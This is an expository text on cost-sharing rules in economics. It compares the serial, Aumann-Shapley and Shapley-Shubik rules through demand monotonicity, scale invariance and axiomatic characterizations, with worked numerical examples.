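This argument depends on each participant wanting a single good. Truchon and Téjédo study participants who each want several, such as gas in summer and gas in winter. The radial serial rule is one version of the serial rule for this setting. It first scales down the larger demands, keeping the proportions between goods, until each participant's demand would cost the same if supplied alone. The participants split the joint cost of these reduced demands equally, and then those who want more pay for the rest. Truchon and Téjédo report that this rule isn't demand monotonic, which means that a participant who asks for more can pay less.

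For example, suppose the cost of a pipeline equals the total demand in the busier season. Participant 1 wants 1 unit in summer and participant 2 wants 2 in winter. Participant 2's reduced demand is 1 unit in winter, so the reduced demands together cost 1 and each participant pays 0.5. Supplying the rest costs another 1, which brings participant 2's bill to 1.5. Now let participant 2 also ask for 1 unit in summer. Its reduced demand becomes 0.5 units in summer and 1 in winter. The reduced demands now total 1.5 units in summer, so each participant pays 0.75 for them. The full demands still cost 2, so participant 2 pays the remaining 0.5. Its bill falls to 1.25, while participant 1's rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The larger demand has again tilted a line. Truchon and Téjédo prove that a participant's bill can't fall if it raises all its demands in proportion, which leaves the line where it was.

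### When several participants ask for more

A rule can pass the test for individual participants but fail it for a group. In *On Demand Responsiveness in Additive Cost Sharing*, Moulin and Sprumont (2004) introduce group monotonicity (also called group demand monotonicity), which requires that if a group of participants ask for more, at least one of them pays no less than before.

The serial rule also satisfies this condition. Suppose that every member of a group $S$ raises its demand and the other participants keep theirs the same. Let $i$ be the member of $S$ with the smallest original demand. Up to time $q_i$, the quantity of every member of $S$ is still growing, both before and after the change, so each has $t$ units at time $t$ in either case. The other participants' quantities don't change, so the path up to time $q_i$ is the same as before, and $i$ pays the same amount for it. After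 that, $i$ pays for its extra units, which can't lower its bill.

When several participants raise their demands together, the proof shows only that at least one of them will not pay less in total. For example, if the homogeneous cost is $\sqrt{y}$ and the demands are 1, 2 and 3, participant 1 might raise its demand to 2 while participant 3 raises its to 3.1. Participant 1's serial bill then rises from 0.58 to 0.82, but participant 3's falls slightly, from 1.04 to 1.03, because participant 1's extra unit makes participant 3's later units cheaper. It would be unreasonable to forbid this, since a participant can benefit from somebody else's order when production has economies of scale.

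Moulin and Sprumont show that neither the Aumann-Shapley rule nor the Shapley-Shubik rule is group monotonic. The earlier counterexample is enough for Aumann-Shapley, since a group may have one member. A counterexample for Shapley-Shubik needs a group of at least two. Let $C = \min(q_1 + q_2, q_3)$, so that each unit of good 3 matched with a unit of good 1 or good 2 costs 1. Participants 1 and 2 want half a unit each, and participant 3 wants one.

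Participant 1 adds 1/2 to the cost if it arrives after participant 3, which happens in half of the orders, so it pays 1/4 on average. Participant 2 also pays 1/4, and participant 3 pays 1/2. Now participants 1 and 2 each double their demand to one unit. Either one alone can match participant 3's unit, so participant 1 adds to the cost only if participant 3 arrives first, participant 1 second and participant 2 last. It then adds 1, but this is one order out of six. Participants 1 and 2 therefore each pay 1/6, less than before, and participant 3 pays 2/3. The serial rule charges the whole cost of 1 to participant 3 in both cases.

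Any single order would have passed the test, because the first member of the group to arrive finds the same participants present, with the same demands, as before the increase, and so pays at least as much as before. But when payments are averaged over orders, participant 1 arrives first in some orders and participant 2 in others. Each one's payment can rise less when it arrives first than it falls when it arrives second, so both can pay less on average.

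Group monotonicity doesn't require equal speeds either. Suppose the facility supplies two units of water for every unit of electricity, whatever the demands are, and each good stops when its demand is met. The member of the group who originally finishes first then takes the role of $i$ in the proof. Moulin and Sprumont call rules of this kind fixed-path methods, because the path is the same for all demands except where each good stops. They find that averages of fixed-path methods remain group monotonic if the paths are "nearby". The straight line is not a fixed path, since its direction depends on the demands.

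*Nearly serial sharing methods* (2004) studies the reverse problem, in which participants contribute inputs and share the output. It requires that if several participants cut their contributions, at least one of them does not receive more. Only a very small class of methods, which the paper calls "nearly serial", satisfies both this condition and more familiar axioms. Sprumont later derived the serial rule itself, using group demand monotonicity as the key axiom.

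### What happens to everybody else

Demand monotonicity and its group version concern the bills of those who ask for more, while Moulin and Sprumont's Solidarity axiom concerns everyone else's. If participant $i$ asks for more, the others' bills shouldn't move in opposite directions. Sprumont (2008), in *Monotonicity and Solidarity Axioms in Economics and Game Theory*, justifies such axioms on the grounds that people should bear responsibility only for their own actions, so a change that none of them caused should affect them in similar ways. At a minimum, nobody should benefit from such a change if somebody else suffers from it.

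This conflicts with another idea about responsibility. Under Moulin and Sprumont's Separability axiom, each participant pays for its own good when the total cost is a sum of separate costs, $C_1(q_1) + \dots + C_n(q_n)$. All path methods satisfy this axiom. *Responsibility and cross-subsidization in cost sharing* associates the axiom with "full responsibility", under which participants with expensive goods can't pass part of the expense on to the others.

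To see the conflict, let participants 2 and 3 want one unit each, and let the cost be

$$C = \sqrt{q_1 + q_2} + q_1 q_3.$$

Participant 1 shares economies of scale with participant 2 but makes supply more expensive for participant 3. If participant 1 wants nothing, participant 2 pays 1 and participant 3 pays 0. If participant 1 wants one unit, the part of the cost that depends on participants 1 and 2 is $\sqrt{2}$, and the part that depends on participants 1 and 3 is 1. Additivity lets us divide the two parts separately. The dummy axiom excludes participant 3 from the first part and participant 2 from the second, and symmetry splits each part equally between the remaining two. Participant 2's bill falls to 0.71, participant 3's rises to 0.5, and participant 1 pays 1.21.

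The serial, Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules all give these bills, so all three violate Solidarity. Moulin and Sprumont prove that every additive method that satisfies Separability violates Solidarity, whether or not it is symmetric. One participant's demand can lower the cost of serving one neighbour and raise the cost of serving another, so charging each neighbour for its own costs lowers the first neighbour's bill and raises the second's.

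A method can satisfy Solidarity if it doesn't have to satisfy Separability. Moulin and Sprumont's quasi-proportional methods measure demands on a chosen scale and divide the total cost in proportion to the results. When one participant asks for more, everyone else's bill is multiplied by the same factor, so those bills all move in the same direction. The drawback is cross-subsidy. If one participant wants a unit of a good that costs 100 and another wants a unit of a good that costs 1, each pays 50.50. Moulin and Sprumont derive these methods from Solidarity, demand monotonicity and the requirement that no participant pay more than someone with a larger demand.

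The alternative is to keep Separability and require Solidarity only when all interactions between goods go in the same direction. If costs are submodular, a larger demand from participant 1 can lower the marginal costs of the other goods but never raise them. Under all three rules, the other participants' quantities grow as before, with at least as much of good 1 present at each stage, so their bills all fall or stay the same. If costs are supermodular, their bills all rise or stay the same. This argument does not apply to the example above because the first part of its cost function is submodular and the second is supermodular.

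In the 2003 draft of the same paper, Moulin and Sprumont state that the methods satisfying Separability, demand monotonicity and the restricted form of Solidarity for submodular costs are the fixed-flow methods. Roughly, a fixed-flow method uses one mixture of paths for all possible demands and cuts it off where the demands are met. The Shapley-Shubik and serial rules are both fixed-flow methods. The Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies the restricted Solidarity axiom, by the argument in the previous paragraph, but it isn't demand monotonic, so it isn't one. Moulin and Sprumont point out in the published version (2005) that most fixed-flow methods aren't group monotonic, with serial cost sharing as an exception.

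### How serious is a falling bill?

In the two-person example, if participant 1 needs only one unit, it can save 1/16 by ordering three and throwing two away. Total cost then rises by 1/4, and participant 2 pays 5/16 more. This is hard to defend as either fair or efficient, and it's a good reason not to use the Aumann-Shapley rule when a few large customers each buy a different good and the goods make each other more expensive.

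The problem is less serious when many customers buy each good. Suppose ten people each want 0.2 units of good 1, for a total of 2 units, and participant 2 still wants one unit of good 2. The Aumann-Shapley price of good 1 is 1/9, so each of the ten pays 0.022. If one of them doubles their order, the price falls only to about 0.098, and their bill rises to 0.039. With this cost function, someone who buys no more than half of a good can never save by ordering a little more of it. The telephone users at Cornell were each too small to have much influence on the price.

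Small customers could still benefit by acting together. If all ten raise their orders from 0.2 to 0.3 units, the price falls to 1/16 and each bill falls from 0.022 to 0.019. Group monotonicity therefore fails even where no individual can gain by raising an order alone. This matters in practice if the customers can coordinate, or if something like a cold winter raises all their demands at once. In the second case nobody has manipulated anything, but participant 2's bill still rises by more than the total cost does.

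Another reason to tolerate falling bills, regardless of the number of customers, is to keep prices uniform. Many people would want customers who buy the same good to pay the same price per unit, which for a homogeneous good means average cost. Friedman and Moulin show that no additive method satisfying the dummy axiom can combine this with demand monotonicity for all cost functions. The serial rule avoids falling bills but gives up the uniform price, even when the good is homogeneous. Anyone who considers a uniform price essential has to accept that, for some combinations of different goods, a participant will pay less by asking for more.

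## Why does the serial rule depend on the units of measurement?

Under the serial rule, all demands grow at the same speed regardless of their size, so a participant's bill can't fall when they ask for more. But two demands can grow at the same speed only if we can compare their amounts. This is easy when everyone wants the same good, but if one participant wants water and another wants electricity, no number of kilowatt-hours naturally corresponds to a litre, so the bills depend on the units we use to measure each good.

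Suppose participant 1 wants three bottles of one good, participant 2 wants one unit of another, and the cost is $C = q_1 q_2$, which comes to 3. On the serial path, both amounts first grow from 0 to 1 at the same rate. The marginal cost of each good at time $t$ is $t$, so each participant pays $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 0.5$ for this stretch. Participant 1 then gets the other two bottles at a marginal cost of 1 each, so participant 1 pays 2.5 in total and participant 2 pays 0.5.

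If we now measure the first good in crates of six, participant 1's demand becomes 0.5, and the same cost function becomes $6q_1q_2$. Both amounts grow to 0.5 at a marginal cost of $6t$, so each participant pays 0.75. This time participant 1 finishes first. Participant 2 gets its remaining half unit at a marginal cost of 3 and pays another 1.5. The bills are 0.75 and 2.25, although both participants want what they wanted before and the total cost is still 3.

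The Aumann-Shapley rule charges each participant 1.5 in both cases. Halfway along the straight line, participant 1 has half its order, whether we call that one and a half bottles or a quarter of a crate.

Koster defines the property that separates the two rules. Multiply the numbers that measure good $i$ by any positive factor $\lambda_i$, and rewrite the cost function so that the same physical quantities cost the same as before:

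$$q_i' = \lambda_i q_i, \qquad C'(y_1, \dots, y_n) = C(y_1/\lambda_1, \dots, y_n/\lambda_n).$$

A rule is scale invariant if $\phi(q', C') = \phi(q, C)$ for all such factors. For example, Koster says the bills shouldn't depend on whether we weigh a good in kilos or tons. In the Aumann-Shapley formula, changing the units multiplies the demand by $\lambda_i$ and divides the marginal cost by $\lambda_i$, so the factors cancel. The Shapley-Shubik rule is also scale invariant, because it uses only the costs of supplying whole demands to different groups.

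### How far the bills can move

If we translate the serial path in the new units back into the old ones, good $i$ grows at speed $1/\lambda_i$, so choosing the units means choosing the relative speeds. In the example, let good 1 grow by $v$ bottles for each unit of good 2. If $v \le 3$, participant 2 finishes first and pays $\int_0^1 vt\,dt = v/2$. If $v \ge 3$, participant 1 finishes first and pays $9/(2v)$. In each case, the other participant pays the rest of the total cost of 3.

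| Unit for good 1 | Demand 1 in that unit | Participant 1 pays | Participant 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredth of a bottle | 300 | 2.995 | 0.005 |
| Bottle | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Pack of three | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Crate of six | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Pallet of 600 | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 2.9925 |

With very small units for good 1, the path adds all of good 2 before it adds much of good 1, and the bills approach 3 and 0. With very large units, it adds all of good 1 before much of good 2, and the bills approach 0 and 3. The Shapley-Shubik rule averages these two limits. Every division in between is the serial division for some choice of unit.

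Participants therefore have a reason to argue about units. When goods make each other more expensive, as here, going first is cheaper, so each participant would want its own good measured in large units. Each would prefer small units if the goods made each other cheaper.

The protection against larger demands also depends on the units, since they determine whose demand is larger. In bottles, participant 1 has the larger demand, so doubling its order from three bottles to six leaves participant 2's bill at 0.5. In crates, participant 2 has the larger demand, and the same change raises participant 2's bill from 2.25 to 3.

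### Taking the scale from the demands

We could try to remove the units by dividing each demand by itself. Every participant then wants exactly 1, and the cost of supplying the fractions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of the demands is

$$D(u_1, \dots, u_n) = C(u_1q_1, \dots, u_nq_n).$$

All the demands are now equal, so the serial path goes straight from $(0, \dots, 0)$ to $(1, \dots, 1)$. In the original units, that path is $tq$, the straight line. By the chain rule, participant $i$ pays

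$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial D}{\partial u_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt = q_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(tq)\,dt,$$

which is its Aumann-Shapley share. The pack of three in the table is an example, since it makes both demands equal to 1.

More elaborate formulas don't help. Suppose we divide $q_i$ by some scale $s_i(q)$ calculated from all the demands. For the units to cancel, multiplying the demands by $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ must multiply $s_i$ by $\lambda_i$. If we start from demands of $(1, \dots, 1)$ and use the actual demands as the multipliers, we get

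$$s_i(q) = q_i\, s_i(1, \dots, 1).$$

The rescaled demand $q_i/s_i(q)$ is therefore constant, whatever participant $i$ asks for. If we treat all goods alike, this constant is the same for every good, so the path is again the straight line.

This also brings back falling bills, because a participant that asks for more again speeds up its own good relative to the others.

### When there is a common scale

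We can't get a scale from the demands alone that keeps the serial rule distinct from Aumann-Shapley, but sometimes the setting provides one. In Moulin and Shenker's original model, a single technology produces one output, so all the demands have the same unit. Changing that unit for everyone at once doesn't affect the bills, because all speeds change by the same factor.

If we replace every amount $q_i$ by $f(q_i)$, with the same increasing function $f$ for all goods and $f(0) = 0$, the bills stay the same even if $f$ is nonlinear. The serial path still raises everybody to the same level until the smallest demand is met, so it passes through the same points, only at different times.

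Bandwidth has a common scale. The users of Shenker's switch all take up part of the same capacity, so it makes sense to compare one user's first tenth with another's. If packets differ in size, we still have to choose between counting packets and counting bits, because the user who sends the most packets may not send the most bits. Pixels can also share a scale. If they all range from black at 0 to white at 255, a step of one means the same change in recorded intensity everywhere in the image.

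In the depot example with demands of 10 and 20, both destinations receive the same product, so we can justify counting their units the same way. But if we counted destination A's shipments in half-units, its demand would also be 20, and its serial bill would rise from 100 to 3,400, the same amount as under the Aumann-Shapley rule.

Money can also provide a scale. If participants contribute money to a joint project, their contributions are already comparable. If they want different goods, we could measure each demand by its market value, but the bills would then depend on prices that may be unrelated to the facility's costs. Suppose a bottle and a unit of good 2 both sell for 1 in the $q_1q_2$ example, which gives bills of 2.5 and 0.5. If the price of a bottle falls to 0.5, participant 1's amount grows twice as fast and the bills become 2 and 1.

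The problem provides no such scale for comparing litres of water with kilowatt-hours of electricity, or a building's floor area with the number of people who use it. Somebody has to decide how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of the other. The same difficulty arises when the features of a prediction model have different units.

### Letting costs set the scale

We can also use the cost function to compare demands by what they cost to supply, even for goods with no common physical unit, such as water and electricity. Researchers have built several versions of the serial rule on this idea.

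The Ordinality axiom in Sprumont's *Ordinal cost sharing* (1998) is stronger than scale invariance. It requires the bills to stay the same under essentially any increasing transformation of the measuring scales, including nonlinear ones. For instance, we can measure a round pipe's size by its diameter or by its cross-sectional area, which grows with the square of the diameter. Let $q_1$ be the diameter and $q_2$ the length, again with $C = q_1q_2$ and demands of 3 and 1. The Aumann-Shapley bills are 1.5 each if we use the diameter, but 1 and 2 if we use the area, because increasing the area at a constant rate makes the diameter grow quickly at first. So Aumann-Shapley is scale invariant but not ordinal. The Shapley-Shubik rule is ordinal because it uses only the costs of combinations in which each demand is either fully met or not met at all.

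Sprumont defines two ordinal extensions of the serial rule. The first, the Axial Serial Rule, works like the radial serial rule from the previous section, but for participants who each want a single good. A participant's stand-alone cost is the cost of supplying that participant alone. The rule reduces the larger demands until their stand-alone costs equal the smallest one, then splits the joint cost equally. It then continues to the next smallest stand-alone cost with the participants who want more.

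For example, let the cost be $C = q_1 + q_2 + q_1q_2$, with demands of three bottles and one unit. The total is 7, and the stand-alone costs are 3 and 1. Reducing participant 1's demand to one bottle lowers its stand-alone cost to 1. The reduced demands together cost 3, so each participant pays 1.5. Participant 1 also pays the remaining 4, for a total of 5.5. Measuring in crates changes none of these costs, so the bills are still 5.5 and 1.5. The ordinary serial rule also gives 5.5 and 1.5 in bottles, but 3.75 and 3.25 in crates.

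The second extension is the Moulin-Shenker rule, which Koster studies in detail. It follows a path on which each unfinished good grows at a speed inversely proportional to its current marginal cost:

$$\gamma_i'(t) = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\gamma(t))} \quad \text{while } \gamma_i(t) < q_i.$$

Participant $i$ pays at a rate equal to marginal cost times speed, which is always 1. All unfinished participants therefore spend money at the same rate, whereas under the ordinary serial rule they receive goods at the same rate. If we measure in crates of six instead of bottles, the marginal cost per unit is six times as high and the speed is one-sixth as high, so the same number of bottles arrives each minute.

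The two rules can give different bills because stand-alone costs ignore how the goods interact. With $C = q_1 + q_2 + q_1q_2^2$ and demands of 3 and 1, the stand-alone costs are again 3 and 1, and the Axial Serial Rule charges 5.5 and 1.5. Under the Moulin-Shenker rule, participant 2's good becomes more expensive at the margin than participant 1's as production grows, so participant 2 takes longer to reach its demand, and the bills are about 5.21 and 1.79.

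Both rules satisfy what Koster calls the serial principle, a stronger form of the protection against larger demands. If participant $i$ pays no more than participant $j$, then any further increase in $j$'s demand leaves $i$'s bill unchanged. The ordinary serial rule doesn't always satisfy this principle, because the participant who demands more units can pay less. Koster also reports Sprumont's result that, among rules satisfying the principle, only the Moulin-Shenker rule has bills that are differentiable in every demand, so the Axial Serial Rule lacks this property.

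Koster adds a characterization of the Moulin-Shenker rule that requires only scale invariance, not full ordinality. Its central axiom is self-consistency. Suppose we first supply part of each participant's demand, chosen so that the rule would charge everyone equally, and then treat the unmet demands as a new problem. Self-consistency requires the two sets of bills to add up to the original bills. The Moulin-Shenker rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies self-consistency and scale invariance, charges nothing to participants who demand nothing, and meets a weak technical condition on very small demands.

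### Where additivity fails

If we use costs to set the scale, the rule is no longer additive. The ordinary serial path doesn't depend on the cost function, so we can add the payments for two costs to get the payments for their sum. If the path does depend on the cost function, two components of the cost may have different paths, and their sum may have a third.

Suppose construction costs $q_1 + q_2 + q_1q_2$, as above, and maintenance costs $q_1 + 3q_2$. The demands are still 3 and 1. If we divide the two costs separately, the construction bills are 5.5 and 1.5. The maintenance bills are 3 each, because each participant pays for its own good. In total, the participants pay 8.5 and 4.5.

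If we combine the accounts, the cost is $2q_1 + 4q_2 + q_1q_2$, and the stand-alone costs are 6 and 4. We now reduce participant 1's demand to two bottles, rather than to one as before. The reduced demands cost 10, so each participant pays 5. Participant 1's third bottle adds 3, which brings the bills to 8 and 5. The Moulin-Shenker rule gives the same bills as the Axial Serial Rule at every step of this example. Participant 1 would prefer a single account and participant 2 would prefer two, so they now disagree about how to keep the accounts instead of which units to use.

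No extension of serial cost sharing to several products satisfies both additivity and scale invariance, which means independence from the units of measurement. Téjédo and Truchon (2001) state this result, which they credit to Kolpin (1996), in *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts*. Kolpin's *Multi-product serial cost sharing* describes the extension as incompatible with additivity, but the result also requires scale invariance, since the Friedman-Moulin version of the serial rule covers several products and is additive.

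A small example shows the conflict, if we also assume the dummy axiom. Two participants each want one unit, and the cost is $4q_1^2 + 4q_1q_2 + 2q_2^2$, for a total of 10. We can write this cost in two ways:

$$2(q_1+q_2)^2 + 2q_1^2 \;=\; (2q_1+q_2)^2 + q_2^2.$$

1. On the left, the first part depends only on total demand. The demands are equal, so the serial rule charges each participant 4. The second part involves only participant 1, who pays 2. The bills are 6 and 4.
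2. On the right, measure good 1 in units half as large. Participant 1's demand becomes 2, and the first part becomes the square of total demand. The original serial formula charges participant 2 half of $2^2$, which is 2, and participant 1 the remaining 7. The second part adds 1 to participant 2's bill. The bills are 7 and 3.

The two answers contradict each other, but additivity requires both to be right. The ordinary serial rule avoids the contradiction because it doesn't allow the change of units in the second calculation. The Axial Serial and Moulin-Shenker rules allow the change, but under them we can't divide the two parts separately and add the results. The Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules satisfy both scale invariance and additivity, but they don't reproduce the serial bills for homogeneous goods. Friedman and Moulin use scale invariance as one of the axioms to characterize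 the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules.

### Limits of a cost-based scale

Cost-based scales also fail for the cost function $q_1q_2$ that we started with. Neither good costs anything without the other, so all stand-alone costs are zero and we can't use them to rank the demands. The Moulin-Shenker equation doesn't help, because every straight line from zero satisfies it. Koster excludes such cases by requiring marginal costs to stay above some positive number, and Téjédo and Truchon require stand-alone costs to increase with demand.

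If we add tiny charges to make the rules work, those charges determine the split. Suppose each bottle and each unit of good 2 costs an extra 0.001. Both rules then charge about 2.5 and 0.5 for demands of 3 and 1. If the extra charge for good 2 is 0.006 instead, they charge about 0.75 and 2.25. Raising the total cost by 0.005 changes the bills as much as switching from bottles to crates did under the ordinary serial rule.

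When each participant wants several goods, such as gas in summer and gas in winter, the radial serial rule reduces all the quantities in proportion. Téjédo and Truchon point out that a city might prefer to cut its summer supply first. Their Path Serial Rule therefore gives each participant a path along which its bundle shrinks. The participant may choose the path, or a planner may impose it. The rule moves the larger bundles back along their paths until their stand-alone costs equal the smallest stand-alone cost, then splits the costs as the Axial Serial Rule does.

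The Path Serial Rule is ordinal if we convert the participants' paths to the new scales along with everything else. It isn't additive, and it doesn't satisfy the full serial principle. Téjédo and Truchon prove that if even one participant wants two or more goods, no rule can satisfy the serial principle and charge equal amounts for equal demands.

Their proof uses two participants and two goods, where the cost of each good is the cube of the total amount. Participant 1 wants $(2, 1)$ and participant 2 wants $(1, 2)$, so the cost is $3^3 + 3^3 = 54$, and at least one of them pays no more than 27. Suppose participant 1 does. By the serial principle, its bill can't change if participant 2 raises its demand to $(2, 3)$. But participant 2 could also have reached $(2, 3)$ from $(2, 1)$, where the two demands are equal and the cost is $4^3 + 2^3 = 72$, so each pays 36. The serial principle again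 keeps participant 1's bill fixed during the increase, so it would have to pay 36, which contradicts the limit of 27. The same argument with the roles reversed covers the other case.

The Path Serial Rule avoids the contradiction by protecting a participant only when those who pay at least as much increase their demands along their own paths. *Heterogeneous cost sharing, the directional serial rule* (Koster, 2006) extends the Moulin-Shenker rule with a similar restriction to rays. It also shows that the full serial principle conflicts with differentiable bills in this more general setting.

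Comparing participants by their stand-alone costs still requires choosing how to weight those costs. Téjédo and Truchon point out that we could multiply one participant's stand-alone cost by a constant before comparing it with the others, as long as we treat participants alike when their goods enter the cost function symmetrically. The resulting rule is still ordinal and protects participants from increases along the others' paths. In the combined construction and maintenance example, counting participant 2's stand-alone cost double changes the bills from 8 and 5 to about 5.63 and 7.38. Téjédo and Truchon argue for unweighted stand-alone costs because, under increasing returns, no group of participants then pays more in total than it would cost to supply that group alone.

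## Which axioms single out each rule?

Friedman and Moulin determine which properties can go together in additive methods that satisfy the dummy axiom, which are the path methods and their averages. They consider four further axioms. Scale invariance means that bills don't depend on the units of measurement, and demand monotonicity means that nobody pays less by asking for more. The other two axioms apply only to homogeneous goods, where the cost is $c(Q)$ and $Q$ is the sum of the demands.

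### Two axioms for homogeneous goods

Average cost pricing for homogeneous goods requires everybody to pay the same price per unit:

$$\phi_i(q, C) = \frac{q_i}{Q}\, c(Q).$$

The upper bound for homogeneous goods places what Friedman and Moulin call a "natural cap" on each bill:

$$\phi_i(q, C) \le c(nq_i).$$

The right-hand side is what the total cost would be if all $n$ participants wanted as much as participant $i$. Participant $i$ never pays more than this, however much the others want.

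The cap is $n$ times the unanimity bound, $c(nq_i)/n$. The serial rule keeps each share at or below the unanimity bound when marginal cost rises, but no rule can do this for every cost function. With $c(y) = \sqrt{y}$ and demands of 1, 2 and 3, the unanimity bounds are 0.58, 0.82 and 1, which add up to 2.39, but the participants have to cover a cost of 2.45.

The cap can be very strict when the first few units are free. Suppose a spring supplies two units of water for free and every further unit costs 1, so that $c(y) = \max(0, y - 2)$. Two users want 1 and 9 units, at a total cost of 8. If both wanted only 1 unit, the cost would be zero, so under the cap the small user must pay nothing.

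| Rule | User who wants 1 | User who wants 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | 0 | 8 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 0.8 | 7.2 |

Only the serial rule respects the cap. It supplies the small user while the water is still free, so that user pays nothing. The Aumann-Shapley rule charges both users the average cost of 0.8 a unit. Under the Shapley-Shubik rule, the small user pays nothing if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second.

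There is a case for both axioms. The small user can point out that there would be no cost if the other user demanded as little. The large user can reply that the water is the same for both, and that neither has a better claim to the free units.

### Three pairs of axioms, three kinds of rule

Friedman and Moulin prove three results about additive methods that satisfy the dummy axiom:

1. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity give the random order values, which generalize the Shapley-Shubik rule by letting some arrival orders count more than others.
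2. Demand monotonicity and the upper bound give the serial rule.
3. Scale invariance and average cost pricing give the Aumann-Shapley rule.

For example, a company that always charges its departments in order of seniority uses a random order value with all the weight on one order. To single out the Shapley-Shubik rule from this family, we need an axiom that prevents the rule from favouring anyone by name. Sun and Sundararajan call this axiom Anonymity in their summary of the result.

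| Rule | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Upper bound | Average cost pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Serial | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aumann-Shapley | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### From axioms to paths

The proofs turn each axiom into a condition on paths. Friedman, in *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, shows that we can build every scale-invariant method from scale-invariant paths, and every demand-monotonic method from demand-monotonic paths. Two participants are enough to show the main steps.

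Demand monotonicity is a surprisingly strong condition. Pick one of participant 1's units, say the $s$-th, and let $g$ be the amount of good 2 that the facility is supplying when that unit arrives. Let $h(q_1)$ be a function that rises from 0 to 1 around $q_1 = s$ and is flat everywhere else. Now consider two cost functions, where $K$ is the largest amount of good 2 that anyone might want:

$$h(q_1)\,q_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_2 + h(q_1)(K - q_2).$$

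Neither cost function decreases as demand rises. Participant 1 pays only for the $s$-th unit, which costs it $g$ under the first function and $K - g$ under the second. Participant 2 pays for the separate term $q_2$. If participant 1 asks for more and the path changes so that $g$ falls, its bill falls under the first function. If $g$ rises, its bill falls under the second. Demand monotonicity rules out both, so $g$ must stay the same. A participant that asks for more must therefore receive its earlier units at the same points in the build-up as before.

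If the method is an average of paths, $g$ can differ from path to path, but the same argument with other price schedules shows that its distribution can't change.

**The serial rule.** Suppose participant 1 wants $a$ units, participant 2 wants more, and the cost is $\max(0, y - 2a)$. Participant 1's bill is capped at $c(2a) = 0$. Participant 1 would have to pay something if any of its units arrived after total output passed $2a$, so all of them must arrive before then. Participant 2 therefore has at most $a$ units when participant 1 reaches $a$. By demand monotonicity, this remains true if participant 1 wants more than $a$. Since this holds for every $a$, participant 2 is never ahead, and the same argument with the roles reversed shows that participant 1 is never ahead either. The two amounts must stay equal until one demand is met, which is the serial path.

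With more participants, we can make the same argument for each pair if the cap also applies to costs that depend only on that pair's total demand. Everyone else is a dummy under such costs.

**The random order values.** Scale invariance means that, for a given demand $q_2$, participant 2's amount $g$ can depend on $s$ and $q_1$ only through $s/q_1$. Demand monotonicity means that $g$ can't depend on $q_1$ at all. Since the same $s$ is a different fraction of each $q_1$, $g$ must be the same for every fraction. Participant 2's amount therefore stays constant while participant 1's order arrives. A path on which only one amount grows at a time, from zero to the full demand, is an arrival order.

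The version in Sun and Sundararajan also requires shares to be continuous as a demand approaches zero. This may matter because no change of units turns a demand of zero into a positive one, so scale invariance can't connect problems where every demand is positive with problems where some demand is zero. Without continuity, a rule might favour one order among three customers but reverse two of them when the third customer's demand falls to zero.

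**The Aumann-Shapley rule.** The third proof builds complicated cost functions out of simple ones. Average cost pricing determines how to divide any function of $q_1 + q_2$. Scale invariance extends this to functions of weighted sums such as $2q_1 + q_2$, because measuring good 1 in units half as large turns the weighted sum into an ordinary total. We can then use additivity to find the shares for other functions.

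For example, take $6q_1^2q_2$ with demands of 1 and 1. It fits into the identity

$$6q_1^2q_2 + 2(q_1+q_2)^3 + 6q_1^3 = (2q_1+q_2)^3 + q_2^3.$$

| Part of the cost | Total | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2q_1+q_2)^3$ | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| $q_2^3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $2(q_1+q_2)^3$ | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| $6q_1^3$ | 6 | 6 | 0 |

On the right-hand side of the identity, participant 1 pays 18 in total and participant 2 pays 10. On the left, they pay 14 and 8 for the two known parts, which leaves 4 and 2 for $6q_1^2q_2$. These are the Aumann-Shapley shares. We can write every polynomial as a combination of powers of weighted sums like these, so the axioms determine the shares for all polynomials. Polynomials can approximate any smooth cost function as closely as we like, which extends the result to all smooth cost functions.

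### Why the other combinations fail

The four axioms form six pairs. Friedman and Moulin state that only the three combinations above are compatible with additivity and dummy. The spring example rules out combining the upper bound with average cost pricing, because the small user would have to pay both 0 and 0.8.

Demand monotonicity conflicts with average cost pricing even when the cost is very simple. Suppose the first unit produced costs 1 and all later units are free, so $c(y) = \min(y, 1)$, and participant 2 wants one unit. If participant 1 also wants one unit, average cost pricing charges each of them 0.5. If participant 1 wants two, average cost pricing charges it 2/3. Under demand monotonicity, participant 1 would still have to pay 0.5, because its first unit arrives at the same points in the build-up as before and its second can arrive only after total output has reached 1, when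 further units are free.

Scale invariance conflicts with the upper bound because the upper bound requires the smaller demand to be filled early, and a change of units can reverse which demand is smaller. With demands of 1 and 9, participant 1 must have its whole order by the time total output reaches 2, when participant 2 has at most one-ninth of its own. If good 1 is measured in units 1/81 the size, the demands become 81 and 9. Participant 2 must then have its whole order by the time the total reaches 18, when participant 1 has at most one-ninth of its own. Under scale invariance the change of units can't affect who finishes first, so each participant would have to finish before the other.

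Any three of the four axioms include at least one of these conflicting pairs, so no method can satisfy three.

The theorem implies that anyone who wants bills that don't depend on units must give up the cap, along with either demand monotonicity or average cost pricing. Each of the three rules satisfies two of the axioms, so to rank the rules we would need a reason from outside the theorem to care more about one pair of axioms than another.

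These trade-offs also depend on requiring additivity and on requiring the axioms to hold for all cost functions. The Moulin-Shenker rule isn't additive, but it is scale invariant, and it respects the cap because it gives the serial shares when the good is homogeneous. For submodular costs, the Aumann-Shapley rule is demand monotonic too, so it satisfies three of the axioms, and average cost pricing no longer conflicts with demand monotonicity.

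### The choice for a single good

The results that single out the serial and Aumann-Shapley rules each use an axiom that already favours the chosen rule when there is only one good. The Aumann-Shapley result uses average cost pricing, which is the Aumann-Shapley rule in that case, and the serial result uses an upper bound that the serial rule guarantees to small users. Much of the difference between the two rules is therefore in how they share the cost of a single good.

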